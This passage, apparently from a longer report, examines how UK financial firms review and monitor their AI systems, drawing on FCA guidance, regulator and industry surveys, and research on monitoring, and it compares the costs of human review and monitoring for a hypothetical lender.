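The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its programmes for testing AI. It adds no rules, and firms remain responsible for how their systems affect customers.

The regulator warned that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's account, *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), relying on manual review can create false comfort while faults in the model remain, and the review can become a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm counting on people to stop bad outcomes should consider whether to change the model or how it uses it. At the lender, a reviewer who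 corrects the same misread bank format 50 times has protected 50 applicants, but an engineer could have repaired the statement reader after the first few corrections.

The FCA's good practices include meaningful human oversight, ongoing monitoring and clear routes for escalating problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) gives an example of targeted review, in which one firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability that its chatbot used to refer customers to human advisers. It also reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

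National Law Review describes some firms that started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Their staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Other firms had gaps in their documentation and systems that were hard to audit. Under these conditions, an alarm would sit unanswered in the lender's shared inbox. Because the review collects examples, it cannot show how common such gaps are or how many wrong decisions they caused.

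The Bank of England (2026) reported from its industry roundtables that the rise of AI agents had challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and setting limits around outcomes. Banks have an interest in that argument, because monitoring may cost them less than employing people to approve decisions, but the regulator also has doubts about manual review.

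### What firms report

A week after the FCA's review, the Bank of England and the FCA published their joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 percent used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94 percent had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Human approval and checks before deployment were widespread, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common.

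That contrast may reflect a gap in controls on data risk rather than a general preference for checkpoints over continuous oversight. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the gap in those narrower terms, with risks such as the leakage of confidential information. Consistent with this, Lewis Silkin mentions leakage testing among the less common controls. A firm that rarely tests for leaks might still check its loan refusals every day, so the survey gives only indirect evidence about monitoring for wrong decisions.

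Four in five of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 percent reported agents with broad autonomy. Most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, according to Legal 500, so 2 percent is about two firms. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10 percent of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included.

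These figures describe agents, and older kinds of software may have more freedom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous survey in the series, found some automated decision-making in 55 percent of AI uses. In 24 percent of those, software made a range of decisions but people handled critical or ambiguous ones, an arrangement that resembles targeted review. These cases made up about 13 percent of all reported uses. The figure is two years old, and it does not show how the software recognised an ambiguous case.

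Systems from outside suppliers are harder to monitor. In the 2026 survey, suppliers provided 39 percent of reported systems and 53 percent of those that mattered most to the firms. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they developed themselves, compared with 24 percent for systems from suppliers. For the most important supplied systems, 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A lender that relies on these can still compare refusals and errors from week to week, because it sees its own decisions, but it will find it harder to identify the cause of a change.

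A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries gives a bleaker picture. FT Longitude, a research business, carried it out with SAS and Microsoft, and IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports these results:

| Answer | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031 | 76% |
| Would use an opaque model if it performed better | 63% |
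| Lack a defined way to switch off models that cross set limits | 42% |
| Continuously retrain or update models | 36% |
| Monitor model drift in real time | 19% |
| Have fully operational, embedded AI governance | 18% |

SAS and Microsoft sell software to banks, so they benefit if readers conclude that banks need more of it. The questions also set a demanding standard. A bank that checks for drift every morning would presumably answer no to "real time", even though checking every second would bring little benefit for faults that show up only in repayments months later. Continuous retraining alone is not a safeguard, since a bank can retrain a model on data containing the same errors. The missing off switches are more worrying, because staff at a lender must be able to stop its software if they learn from an alarm that it is refusing thousands of people by mistake.

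The expectation that banks will automate credit decisions by 2031 need not conflict with the British firms' caution. The first survey covered AI in general several years ahead, while the second covered agents that firms had deployed or planned.

### Why these answers are weak evidence

The two surveys may be biased in opposite directions. The British firms were answering their own regulators, so they had reason to describe their controls favourably. The sponsors of the international survey benefit if it finds gaps in controls. A large sample would not correct either bias, and the firms that agree to answer may differ from those that don't.

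Organisations with very different practices can all answer "yes". Gujarat's regulator could have said truthfully that it monitored factory chimneys continuously, although pollution did not detectably improve. Cigna could have said that it tracked its doctors' reviews every month. A lender's "yes" might mean that an analyst investigates each alarm within a day, or that nobody has opened the dashboard since it was installed.

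Percentages of systems can also mislead because the ten largest users in the 2026 British survey accounted for 43 percent of all reported AI systems. A change at one big bank can therefore move the overall percentage more than changes at many small firms. Comparisons with 2024 also need care because, according to Legal 500, the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since then.

Neither survey measured whether customers received better decisions. Regulators could get closer to measuring this by asking each firm when each of its last ten faults began, when an alarm revealed it and when engineers repaired it. They could also inspect the records behind a random sample of answers. Firms with better monitoring might report more faults, so regulators would need to judge how quickly firms responded as well as how many faults they found.

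### How mature the methods are

Rao and colleagues studied monitoring. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others by following references and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring, including checks on whether a system works as intended, whether people can use it well and whether it follows the law.

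Participants complained that they had no agreed standards or vetted tools. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Organisations also struggled to build one monitoring tool for all their systems, because different uses need different measures. Others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. Participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected these factors.

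The workshops asked people to name gaps and obstacles, so the number of complaints does not measure how often monitoring fails. The work is also mainly about generative AI, such as large language models. Lenders have had established measures of drift for ordinary credit models for years, though these can mislead, as Singh's false alarms in small groups showed. The lender will find the least guidance for its statement reader, if that is a language model.

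NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the publication, lists open questions that include how often to monitor, whether this should depend on risk, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. The lender can partly answer the first question from the earlier calculations, in which daily checks helped much more with large faults than with small ones. Deciding how to combine automated and human checks is harder. Workshop participants asked how human annotation should work alongside a language model that grades another model's output. If both models make the same mistakes, the grades will look good despite the errors, so people would still have to read a sample of the output.

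### What review and monitoring cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It put the supplier's compliance costs at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These were forecasts by an institution that wanted the law to pass. The oversight estimate also shows that the Commission had little human work in mind. At the invented price of €10 for each of the lender's 15-minute reviews, €8,000 would pay for 800 files a year, fewer than the lender's reviewers read in two working days.

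Former Cigna executives put the cost of a reviewed denial at a few hundred dollars, which is far higher, but medical claims require more expensive staff. Rao and colleagues list money, computing power and the difficulty of hiring qualified people among the barriers to monitoring. The EPA's estimates for air monitors suggest that checking more often need not cost proportionately more.

The lender can make its own rough comparison, again with invented prices:

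| Arrangement | Hours of reading a month | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with 15 minutes for every file | 25,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Targeted review of 12,000 files | 3,000 | €120,000 |
| Monitoring by reading 10 files a day | 75 | €3,000 |

The monitoring cost in the last row is far too low, because the lender must also pay for engineers, software, storage and the investigation of false alarms. Suppose the total is €50,000 a month. In the earlier example, daily monitoring detected a large fault sooner than a quarterly audit would have, preventing about 10,000 wrong decisions. If each wrong decision cost €400, catching that fault would save about €4 million, enough to pay for between six and seven years of monitoring.

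That calculation counts applicants' losses as well as the lender's. If the lender bears only €50 of each error, catching a fault of that size saves it €500,000, so it has to catch one every ten months to break even. A lender that rarely has such faults might reasonably choose the quarterly audit on financial grounds, even though monitoring would be worth the expense to everyone affected.
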